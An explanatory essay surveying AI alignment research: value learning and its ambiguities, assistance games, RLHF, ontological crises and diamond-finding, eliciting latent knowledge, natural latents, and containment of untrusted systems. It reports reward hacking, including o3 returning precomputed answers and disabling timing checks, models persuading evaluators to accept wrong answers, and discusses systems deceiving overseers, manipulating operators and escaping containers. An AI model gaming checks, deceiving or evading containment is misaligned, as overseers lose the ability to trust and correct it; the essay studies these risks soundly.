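Armstrong and Mindermann show how serious this limitation is. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's skills and biases. Even complete information about what the person would do in every situation gives a machine only the result of applying p to R. For any reward function, there is a planner that produces the same behaviour, for instance one that ignores its input and always does what this person does. They conclude that a machine with only this evidence can't rule out disaster, because whatever it does, some reward function consistent with the evidence makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

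Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not help here to choose the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists always do when many theories fit. Two minus signs turn a program that describes someone as pursuing R competently into one that describes them as pursuing −R and getting everything backwards. Both programs predict the same behaviour and are almost equally long. Other absurd explanations, such as a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person in fact does, are shorter than the sensible one, which has to list the person's actual biases.

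This argument isn't conclusive, since the length of a program depends on the programming language, and they admit that in some languages the sensible explanation would be shortest. They have to appeal to "reasonable" languages, which nobody knows how to define. But choosing a language to make the sensible explanation shortest means assuming in advance which explanation is right. They conclude that someone has to do this, because inferring values requires assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and observation alone can't supply them.

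People make such assumptions about each other all the time. For example, a man who smokes every day and says he wants to quit may mean it but have a compulsion to smoke, or he may like smoking and be saying what his doctor wants to hear. Further smoking would be consistent with both explanations. His friends may still agree on which is right, because they take his regret seriously and know what compulsion is like. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this kind of agreement that humans share the missing assumptions, and they hope to give some of them to machines. That seems reasonable, but no amount of behavioural data will reveal whether an assumption is wrong.

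Christiano reached a similar view by a different argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay on Arbital. He considers the plan of observing a user, inferring what they want and helping them get it. He likes that people can start building such systems at once. To isolate the hard part, he assumes that the machine has unlimited computing power and a complete record of what a person would do in any circumstances, and argues that even then nobody knows how to extract the person's values. The difficulty is in modelling human error. A crude model is enough in narrow domains, where people act fairly rationally. But to do better than people, a machine needs a model of human error that specifies which parts of their behaviour to improve on. A machine that treated everything people do as deliberate could at best imitate them. Christiano also doubts that progress in cognitive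 science will solve the problem, and thinks it more likely to show that the question had no well-defined answer.

He is asking for more than most applications need. A system can avoid many disasters if it has learned that people don't want to die or lose their homes, and it could learn this under almost any plausible account of human error. The objection matters more as people rely on a system's judgement in cases where their own can't guide them.

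### Whose values

All of this concerns one person's values. For groups, the companion survey's section on ethics raises the question of which values a system should preserve, given how much people disagree, and "who should get to decide that and when?" Soares and Fallenstein warn that complete control over a superintelligent system would give its operators unprecedented power, so it matters that the system also serves the common interest. They then leave the philosophy aside. They think someone has to solve value learning whichever ethical view is right.

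The separation is only partial. As in the example of the desk, behaviour doesn't fix the scale of a utility function, so a machine that adds up several people's utilities has to decide how much one person's preference counts against another's. Bostrom has suggested a sort of parliament in which delegates represent different moral views and bargain. This avoids the need for a common scale, but the number of seats each view gets then determines how much it counts. The survey also notes the risk that any such compromise settles on an outcome that one or two views rate very highly and most of the others dislike or don't understand.

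### Teaching the robot

A year after the agenda, Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley identified two flaws in having a robot simply watch people and adopt the rewards it infers (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The obvious one is that a robot that sees people wanting coffee in the morning could come to want coffee itself, when its objective should be for the people to get what they want. The other is that someone efficiently making coffee for themselves is a poor teacher, because they won't show the robot where the spare beans are or what to do if somebody leaves the pot on the hotplate.

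Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore define a game in which a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows. Because the robot is rewarded according to the human's actual reward function, it has a reason to learn that function, and the human has a reason to teach it. Later writers call such games assistance games. The off-switch game is a smaller game of a similar kind.

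One of their examples involves paperclips and staples. The human values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items, in any combination. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Here θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples.

Acting alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each item, worth 1. A robot that expects expert behaviour concludes from two staples that θ is below 0.5. If it initially considered all values equally likely, its average estimate is now 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the human. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 in the demonstration and gains 4.1 from what the robot makes. The best demonstration therefore differs from what the human would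 do alone, even when the robot assumes that the two are the same.

This improves on passive observation and makes asking questions and giving lessons part of the theory. The game is hard to solve, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduced it to a problem with a single decision-maker, but that problem still has a huge number of possible actions. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the fact that the human knows the reward to reduce the computation by an exponential factor. The method also works with models of humans who are not perfectly rational. In its solutions, the human teaches and the robot interprets the human's actions as teaching.

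However, a robot designed to learn from teaching can infer too much from the actions of someone who isn't teaching it. The theory also assumes that the human knows exactly what they want and doesn't change their mind. The problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains unsolved, because the theory only moves it into the model of the human player.

### Learning from human feedback

Developers adopted a method that resembles a different suggestion in the agenda. After discussing inverse reinforcement learning, Russell and colleagues mention approaches that make other assumptions about the person, and cite a 2005 paper by Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani on learning preferences from comparisons. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind combined comparisons with deep learning. People repeatedly watched two short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one. About 900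 of these judgements were enough to teach the robot a backflip, which nobody knew how to specify as a formula. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, later became a standard way to train chatbots.

It works in two stages. A reward model first learns to score outputs so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the formula from the tea example with β fixed at 1. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The first stage is value learning in the agenda's sense, and it has all the ambiguities of the noisy-choice model. It also raises again the question of whose values count, because a standard reward model learns from a pool of people as if they were one person. If 60% of them mildly prefer A and 40% find it deeply offensive, A gets the higher score.

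The second stage brings back the problem that value learning was meant to avoid, because the chatbot now pursues a fixed signal. In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured the effect by using one large reward model in place of human judgement and training smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised a chatbot against a small model, both models' scores rose at first, but then the large model's score fell while the small model's kept rising, as Goodhart's law suggests. People can be exploited in a similar way. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that feedback training made a model more persuasive on difficult reading questions without making it more accurate. The rate at which human evaluators with limited time accepted its wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points.

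Developers now also train models with automatic rewards, such as whether a program passes its tests, and agents have learned to game those as well. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of research engineering tasks, or about 30%. In one task, it was supposed to speed up a program but instead returned the answer that the scoring code had already computed and disabled the step needed to time the program properly. On a larger set of more ordinary tasks the rate was 0.7%, possibly because the model could not see the scoring code there. METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour was what the user had intended, and it answered no each time.

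This is very close to what Soares and Fallenstein expected of a system that understands its makers' intentions but isn't motivated by them. Language models have made understanding those intentions much easier than it looked in 2015. A current model can usually tell that the park keeper should admit the ambulance, and it learned this from text, without a utility function for the law. Getting a system to act on that understanding remains difficult.

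Assistance games might help, because the agent in these games treats approval as evidence about what people want. It can discount that approval if it has evidence that a person approved only because they couldn't see what had happened. For years researchers could solve these games only in tiny worlds. In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw, Russell and colleagues trained an assistant called AssistanceZero to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. The assistant wasn't told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses the player had in mind. It plans ahead while predicting both the player's actions and the rewards. It did better than assistants trained by imitation or by standard reinforcement learning, and human players needed significantly fewer actions to finish their houses with its help. The method still needs an accurate model of how players behave. In Minecraft, researchers can build that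 model from recordings of people playing, and they can check the inferred goal against the house the player was trying to build.

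## Ontological crises: goals stated in terms of a mistaken world model

The Minecraft assistant and the player it helps both describe a house as blocks in a grid. A more capable system may come to describe the world in terms its designers never used, which can lead to an ontological crisis. The name comes from the agent's ontology, the set of things and states it uses to model the world.

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* illustrates the problem with the example of an AI whose goal is to maximise the number of human souls that go to heaven. The AI starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance, but once it has a complete scientific understanding of humans, it discovers that there are no souls, and it is unclear what it should do next. The survey also raises the question of whether goals can safely refer to people instead of arrangements of atoms, or to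 a classical universe when the real one is quantum or simulated.

Russell and colleagues never use the term "ontological crisis" in their *AI Magazine* article, but they come close to the subject in two sentences in the discussion of validity. They recommend studying how learned versions of high-level human concepts would generalise, or fail to, "in radically new contexts", citing a paper by Tegmark. They also list the question of how agents embedded in their environments should reason, citing a report by Soares and a paper by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. Neither sentence mentions goals that lose their meaning.

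Two of the three cited works discuss the problem. Tegmark (2014), in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, gives the soul example, which the survey repeats almost word for word. Soares's report, which MIRI released on 22 January 2015, has a section on the problem under another name and refers to the 2011 paper that introduced the term. The third work, Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), defines a measure of intelligence for agents computed by their environment and takes the agent's utility function as given. A reader of the magazine could therefore find the problem only by following up the references, which don't include the 2011 paper.

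### De Blanc's corridor

Peter de Blanc's 2011 paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, written for the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), describes an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not refer to them at all. A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because it has the same problem as reward signals, which an agent may manipulate.

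He works with models that have a finite number of hidden states. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state. A second table, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model comes with a utility function U₀. To value the states of the new model, de Blanc looks for a map φ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states, and takes the average:

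U₁(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) × U₀(old state)

The map should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are nearly identical, the map should be nearly one-to-one. De Blanc expects this case to be common because both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other.

To find φ he also needs a map back, from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it may not be an exact inverse. He then tests predictions by a detour. Start from a new state, translate it into the old model, let the old model predict the result of an action, and translate the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and sensor readings should agree as well:

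φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ and A₀φ ≈ A₁

The same should hold with the two models exchanged. De Blanc scores each mismatch using a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, then searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total score.

De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map that his program found. The last column applies the same map to a goal he did not consider.

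| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second square from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 | 0 |

The agent still goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. De Blanc admits that one could, at a stretch, also defend the square next to it, since the corridor is longer than the agent thought. His method chooses the end because the agent can observe when it is there, which links the end in its old model to the end in the new one. No observation identifies the middle square in this way, so a goal that involved it would translate imprecisely.

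De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it covers only this class of models and takes too much computation for large ones. Even in the corridor, the search got stuck at several different solutions, and he reports the best of ten runs. He leaves open what to do if the agent gets new sensors, or if the two models are continuous or use time steps of different lengths. Another weakness is that the method always returns an answer. Each new state's probabilities have to add up to one, so φ will match it to some mixture of old states even when nothing in the old model corresponds to it, as with the souls.

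### Two maps with the same score

A smaller example shows how much the choice of map can matter. Suppose a robot believes that there are two dark rooms that its sensors cannot tell apart, and that its only action takes it from one to the other. Being in the first room is worth 1 and being in the second 0. The robot then learns that there are three rooms, and the best map matches them to the old first room with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Under de Blanc's rule, these probabilities are also the values of the three rooms.

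Now exchange the two old rooms in that map. The old rooms have the same sensor readings, and the action treats them alike, so every prediction in the detour test stays the same. The second map gets exactly the same score as the first, but it reverses the robot's preferences:

| New room | Value under the first map | Value under the second map |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 |

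Remembering which room the robot had started in would break the tie, but de Blanc's criterion compares only the structure of the models. Exact ties require a symmetry like this one, which would be rare in a detailed model of the world, but near ties could be just as harmful. The score measures how well a map preserves predictions, and a map that scores slightly better may translate the goal much less accurately.

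Room B raises a different difficulty, which is that someone has to decide whether half a match deserves half the value. No observation could settle this, because the two old rooms never existed. Room B's value of 0.5 therefore doesn't reflect ordinary uncertainty, although the robot would assign the same value if it thought there was an even chance of being in the good room.

### An agent inside the world it models

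Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, approaches the problem through the theory of ideal learners. In Ray Solomonoff's theory, a predictor receives a stream of bits from an unknown computer program. The predictor gives every program of length n a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more, and drops each program that gets a bit wrong. Marcus Hutter's AIXI extends this theory with actions and rewards. Both are uncomputable, but they define exactly what a learner is trying to do.

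They also place the learner outside the world it is learning about. A real agent is part of that world and runs on its physics, and Soares calls the corresponding learning problem naturalized induction. Limiting Solomonoff's predictor to a realistic amount of computation does not solve this problem. If the predictor considers only programs that run for at most t steps between observations, it needs more than t steps to run them all. Any universe that contains the predictor must then also run for more than t steps, so the predictor assigns zero probability to its own existence.

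In another of Soares's examples, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one, or it can do a very long calculation to crack the box open and take all ten. The box destroys the prizes if its thermometer detects too much heat from the agent's hardware. The result therefore depends on how much heat the agent gives off while deciding. AIXI cannot represent this, because in its model an agent affects the world only through the actions it chooses.

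Orseau and Ring go furthest in removing the boundary between agent and environment. In their framework, the programmers choose an initial program of limited length, and from then on the environment runs it and can alter or destroy it. Soares objects that the framework requires a probability distribution that already describes one's beliefs about the environment, so it explains little about how an embedded agent should form them. The framework also doesn't address how to translate goals when the agent's world model changes. In one of their examples, the world is a grid of cells and the agent scores 1 as long as a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. That goal is defined in the world's real basic units, so no discovery about physics could upset it.

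*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) later brought these questions together in a survey of the problems that arise when theories treat an agent as cleanly separate from its environment. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* objects that AIXI defines rationality using an agent much bigger than the world it has to learn about.

### Looking for diamond

Soares's report discusses ontological crises under the name "ontology identification." To avoid philosophical questions, he picks a goal that seems completely precise. The agent's score is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, added up over time, so it should make as much diamond as it can. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* uses the same task and also gives the agent unlimited computing power. These simplifications leave the question of how to connect the goal to the agent's model of the world.

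An ideal learner's model of the world can be any program that fits its observations. No part of such a program is labelled "carbon", so the agent needs a procedure for finding the atoms. This is already hard if the program simulates atoms one by one. If it simulates quantum fields, some patterns will still correspond to what chemists call atoms, but Soares expects the correspondence to be "convoluted and full of edge cases". The procedure also has to work for physics nobody has discovered yet. Soares and Fallenstein therefore also ask which types of model make the search feasible, and they suggest work on models with several levels of description.

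Restricting an agent to models written in terms of atoms might not preserve the intended meaning of its goal. *Ontology identification*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, considers an agent of this kind that can model the world only with the classical physics of 1900. The agent could explain quantum effects by supposing that it lives in a simulation on a giant computer built of classical atoms, since such a computer can simulate quantum physics. By its own definition, real diamond would then exist only outside the simulation, and its goal would not include the diamonds that its makers had in mind.

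The same mechanism suggests an answer to the survey's "Now what?" De Blanc writes that an agent must resolve the crisis before it can plan. That is true of an agent that holds one model at a time, but an agent that spreads its belief over many models can carry on. Suppose the soul-saving AI becomes 99.9% sure that there are no souls. If there are none, all its actions score zero, and so

EU(action) = 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × (souls saved if souls exist)

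The first term is the same for every action, so the remaining 0.1% determines the AI's choice, and it goes on filling churches. An observer would see no change in its behavior. This may be harmless with churches, but in general an agent with a badly grounded goal will act on whichever unlikely theory gives the goal a meaning.

### Tegmark's version and the disagreement about mappings

Tegmark thinks the difficulty affects every goal people might care about. He argues that, quantum effects aside, a truly well-defined goal would specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. But there may be no end of time in physics, and an arrangement achieved earlier will usually not last. Words such as "good" and "meaningful" come from preferences that humans evolved in a particular environment. The vast majority of possible arrangements contain no stars, planets or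 people, so human preferences are no guide to how good they are.

He argues that only goals stated in purely physical quantities are certain to stay well defined as an AI learns more, and he knows of no such goal that anyone should want. Maximising entropy would lead to a uniform, dead universe. Maximising the amount of consciousness could favour ten billion people in unbearable suffering over nine billion happy ones. He also finds it hard to see how one interpretation of "utility" or "meaning" would "naturally stand out as special".

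Physical quantities are a less secure basis for goals than Tegmark supposes. De Blanc's example of a goal that a new theory upsets is a temperature, and the entropy of a system depends on how one groups its microscopic states. Ordinary concepts can be useful without having a value for every arrangement of particles. Tegmark accepts that goals can be clear when the time and setting are limited, as in a game of chess or a drive across town. His argument is much stronger against an agent that remakes the universe than against one that runs a hospital for a year.

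De Blanc and Soares are more hopeful that a good mapping exists and that the task is to find it. Soares considers it plausible that any detailed model of a world containing diamond has some part that roughly corresponds to atoms. This seems right for diamond. Quantum mechanics made physicists revise what an atom is, but chemistry still worked and jewellers could identify diamonds as before.

For other concepts, the mapping is partly a decision. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a person's breathing, heartbeat and brain function stopped at nearly the same time, and "dead" covered all three. Ventilators then allowed the heart to keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating such patients as dead. Medical facts guided the committee, but no fact about the old concept determined the answer, so its members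 had to consider what people wanted the concept for. A more capable AI could produce many more cases like this, for example by running a detailed simulation of a human brain.

The system could ask people when it meets such a case, as a value learner would. But it would then have to describe the case in words they understand, and they would have to be able to trust the description.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

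In December 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center published a long report on this problem, *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It has learned to predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose predicted video looks best. A thief could take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The AI's internal calculations may well reflect the theft, since it has to model the screen to predict the video, but the video would not show it.

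The natural remedy is to train a second program, the reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on cases where they know the answer. But two very different reporters would answer every training question correctly. One translates what the AI has worked out into human terms, while the other predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, and in those cases nobody can label the correct answer.

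Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider several training methods that might favour the translator, and for each they construct a case in which it would still produce the imitator of human beliefs. For example, penalising complicated reporters could fail if the AI models the world very differently from a person, because translating its model may then be more complicated than imitating a person. They set a strict standard, rejecting a method if they can tell any plausible story in which it goes wrong, but they do not show that such stories are likely.

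Experiments on language models have been more encouraging, with important qualifications. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for knowledge inside a model without using labels. They searched its internal activity for a pattern that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one, as the probabilities of their being true should. The next year Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that many patterns unrelated to truth also meet this condition. In some of their tests, the method found the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt instead of the model's knowledge.

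Alex Mallen and colleagues, also in 2023, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity in cases without the errors. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in performance between the truthful and untruthful settings, and still recovered 75% on questions harder than those in its training data. The models had therefore kept a usable representation of the right answer while giving the wrong one. However, people could check and express the answers to all the questions, so the experiment did not test the harder case of concepts for which people have no words.

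### Natural latents

Christiano and his colleagues assume the worst case for how an AI's concepts might differ from people's. The researcher John Wentworth, by contrast, has argued that many kinds of mind in the same environment will settle on roughly the same concepts. He calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis.

There is a fair amount of evidence for it. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which they could not do unless they had already singled out most of the things that words might refer to. Researchers have also found apparent representations of human concepts inside neural networks, and they can sometimes merge parts of separate networks into one that works, which suggests that the networks represent things in similar ways. The network findings are weaker grounds for optimism than they seem, because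 language models learn from human writing and the networks are similar in design. A current model can explain a chemist's concept of an atom in terms of quantum mechanics, but it learned this from people who had already worked out how the two relate.

Wentworth and Lorell ask when a translation is guaranteed. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the parts by something they do not observe directly, called a latent variable. Two conditions matter:

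- *Mediation:* once one knows the latent, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
- *Redundancy:* one can work out the latent from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is called natural. Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring either of two well-separated portions gives the temperature. Given the temperature, the detailed motion of the molecules in one portion gives no information about the motion in the other.

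The theorem is that if Alice's latent is natural, any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation determines it. Because Bob's latent satisfies mediation, it must contain everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. That includes Alice's latent, which can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone.

The converse holds too. X₁ and X₂ each satisfy mediation, so Bob could use either as his latent. For a guarantee to cover every possible Bob, Alice's latent must therefore be computable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. This direction assumes that Alice's latent satisfies mediation, which is essential according to a comment on the forum version of *Natural Latents*. Without that assumption, a concept with only one possible value would also qualify, since it can be computed from anything.

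This is a result about ontological crises if Alice stands for an agent's old model and Bob for its new one. An agent whose goal refers to a natural latent will still be able to express the goal after it changes its model, even if nobody foresaw the new physics. This is a large step forward, because de Blanc had only a search procedure and one example. The result also explains why his temperature agent should recover from learning quantum mechanics and the soul-saving AI should not. No observation can determine whether a soul has reached heaven, so that concept fails the redundancy condition.

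The theorem proves only that a function translating the new latent into the old one exists, and finding that function inside a large neural network is a separate task. The theorem also requires the two models to agree in their predictions about X₁ and X₂, and many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Nobody has shown that "flourishing" or "consent" is natural in this sense, and the example of death suggests that some important concepts stop being natural when technology separates things that used to go together.

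Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, also from 2025, approaches the same question through the storage of information. Classical information theory deals with encoding data that someone will read in full. Eisenstat's theory is also meant to explain how to choose latent variables, as Demski writes in *Condensation*. A good set of concepts lets someone find what is relevant to a question without reading everything else, which *Condensation and Relevance* compares to using a library's card catalogue. According to *Elementary Condensation*, the main claim is that data has a right set of concepts, on which any two sufficiently good modellers will agree. Eisenstat proves that the concepts in perfectly efficient schemes correspond exactly, once each is combined with the more general concepts above it, but such schemes exist only for data with a special structure.

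Most real concepts are approximate, and Wentworth and Lorell extend their theorem to cover them. In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results nearly always agree. Seeing one batch leaves, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the other, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that someone who thinks in terms of the coin's bias can work out Carol's result with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

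The average uncertainty comes almost entirely from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which make up about 6% of the possibilities. For those coins, the result is close to a toss-up, and the translation between the two ways of thinking nearly fails. An agent that encounters coins at random will seldom notice this problem, but an agent whose goal leads it to seek out nearly fair coins will face it constantly.

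## Containment: limiting what an untrusted system can affect

Russell and colleagues suggest containment in case the problems of validity and control remain unsolved. Containment limits what an agent can affect, so that it does less harm if its goals translate badly into its new model of the world.

That condition makes containment a fallback. Engineers would have much less reason to contain a system if they could give it the right goals and correct it whenever they had got the goals wrong. Containment does not improve the system itself, but is meant for cases where both of these methods have failed or where nobody can tell whether they have worked.

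With a container, the likely attacker is the program that the owners chose to run, whereas the short-term half of the agenda deals with intruders, malware and the bugs that let them in. Russell and colleagues expect that "defending against attacks from within a system" will raise interesting questions for computer security. They also think that, from the viewpoint of cryptography, defenders seem to have the advantage over attackers. That is less reassuring for a container than for an encrypted message, because the owners of a contained system want some information to leave it.

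If a general container for AI systems proves too hard to build, Russell and colleagues suggest designing a particular system and its container together, an idea they take from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The container would then only have to handle the inputs, outputs and hardware its designers chose, rather than any system someone might put in it.

### From confinement to leakproofing

In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described the "confinement problem" of how to let a program work on private data while making sure it doesn't pass the data on. This is difficult partly because even legitimate outputs, such as an ordinary bill for the work, carry a little information about the data. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) traces the idea from Lampson to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, who extended it to AI.

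In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that people should first restrict advanced AI to simulated worlds until they understood how it tended to behave. He also thought that a truly leakproof simulation, from which no information escaped, would be "impossible, or at least pointless". In *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011), Yampolskiy tried to state Chalmers's problem formally and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. The agenda cites this paper as its source on containers, with the date 2012.

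Yampolskiy claimed only that the protocol "might delay" harm while people benefited from the system. In *The AI containment problem*, published by the Institute of Art and Ideas, he calls long-term, secure confinement unlikely and hopes to give researchers "a little more time" to find a permanent solution.

Soares and Fallenstein warn against using the extra time that containment provides to have the contained system work on the permanent solution. They argue that it isn't safe to give any problem to a highly intelligent agent that has a reason to deceive its programmers. People would have to check the system's work, since they contained it because they didn't trust it.

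### Answers as influence

In *Thinking inside the box*, FHI researchers Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) discuss an "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions. They conclude that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but could still be dangerous. Armstrong goes further in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, where he calls oracles "strictly safer than general AIs". He still thinks they are "not particularly safe", since people can fall for manipulation or become dependent on the answers.

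The stronger comparison is right for the same system with and without the power to act, because with that power the system could still bring about anything it could through answers alone. The comparison could fail in practice if people who believed oracles were safe took fewer precautions or followed an oracle's advice on more subjects.

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* notes that nobody has substantiated the common assumption that oracles are safe. The word "oracle" covers both tools with no goals and agents whose goal is to answer accurately. Gaining knowledge is an instrumental subgoal for such an agent, so it might shape its answers to get users to run experiments it would learn from.

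Yampolskiy considered restricting a system to yes-or-no answers. Suppose a team has about a million candidate drugs and enough money to develop one. Each answer can halve the list, so twenty answers are enough to single out one compound (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). Those answers may save the team years of work if the system is trustworthy, but they would also let an untrustworthy system determine which compound the team makes. Allowing only ten answers leaves about a thousand compounds for the team to choose among, which makes the system both less influential and less useful.

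*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* follows Chalmers in pointing out that a completely contained machine, one that reveals nothing, cannot help with any real-world problem.

The exchange is better for tasks where people can more easily check an answer without trusting its source. A proof checker can confirm a mathematical proof, so the owners need to learn only that the statement is true. A drug is harder to check, because trials can miss a harm that appears years later. Advice on running an economy is harder still, since people have to act on it before they can see whether it was good.

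### Limiting abilities and shaping motives

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises Bostrom's two classes of methods for controlling a superintelligence. *Capability control* limits what the system can do. Its makers might confine it, make it depend on rewards that people control, give it inferior hardware or data, or have it shut down automatically if it becomes too dangerous. *Motivation selection* shapes the system's goals. Developers could write ethical rules into it, train it to keep within certain limits, give it a procedure for finding better moral rules, or extend a mind that is already benign, such as a human brain. Value learning is a form of motivation selection.

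Bostrom regards capability control as at best temporary, because anyone who builds a superintelligence presumably means to use it eventually. Some capability control methods also depend on what the system believes about people. A system that works for rewards may doubt that its operators will deliver them or recognise when it has earned them.

Soares and Fallenstein, researchers at MIRI, put even more weight on motives. They expect it to be hard to restrict what a superintelligent agent can do, because powerful search processes use resources in ways their designers didn't foresee. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to try to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The algorithm instead produced a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. Soares and Fallenstein therefore want agents that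 have no incentive to escape, which is part of what they mean by corrigibility. They still grant that research into reliable containment could be fruitful, so they differ from Yampolskiy mainly over priorities.

Combining safe goals with containment may reduce risk less than tests on harmless systems suggest, because a system with dangerous goals may be trying to get out. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has dangerous goals, and a container fails 1% of the time in tests with harmless systems. Multiplying these gives a one in a thousand chance that both safeguards fail. But if the container fails half the time against a system with dangerous goals, the real risk is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, which is fifty times as high.

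MIRI can fairly conclude from this that a container is weakest when people need it. A defender of containers can reply that the risk would be 10% without one. These numbers are invented. The second failure rate is still the one that matters, and it is much harder to measure than the first.

### Software, hardware and operators

The companion survey expands the agenda's paragraph into about three pages of questions. It divides containment into software, hardware and the people who operate the system. The last, which it calls psychological containment, means preventing a system from manipulating its operators, and the survey looks for lessons in how governments prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It also lists "uptake" among the properties of a good container, since researchers will avoid one that slows their programs or lacks familiar tools. Unlike the agenda, the survey recommends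 containers even when validity and control seem to have been dealt with, as an extra safeguard during testing. Its main reservation is that the owners will eventually want to use the system, and a system that understands this may behave well until they trust it. The survey therefore concludes that insight into the system's reasoning may matter "even more so than containment per se".

Later work on containers has mostly focused on their use for testing. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) offer guidelines for developers of containment software for "intelligent programs of all levels", so that researchers can study an agent with a certain level of safety. This goal is more realistic than containing a superintelligence permanently, and it makes containers useful long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

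### What the halting problem rules out

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that total containment is impossible in principle. They start from the halting problem, which is to determine whether a computer program will finish or run forever on a given input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and every input. If one could, someone could write a program that applied the procedure to itself and then did the opposite of what it predicted.

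Suppose now that a function Harm(R, D) always determines correctly whether running program R on input D will harm humans. A perfect controller would run the program when the answer is no and block it when the answer is yes. Take any program T with any input I, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Do something that harms humans.

The new program reaches the second step only if T finishes. Harm would therefore return yes for the new program exactly when T halts on I, which would solve the halting problem. No algorithm can do that, so no such function exists. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program and can take at least one harmful action. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

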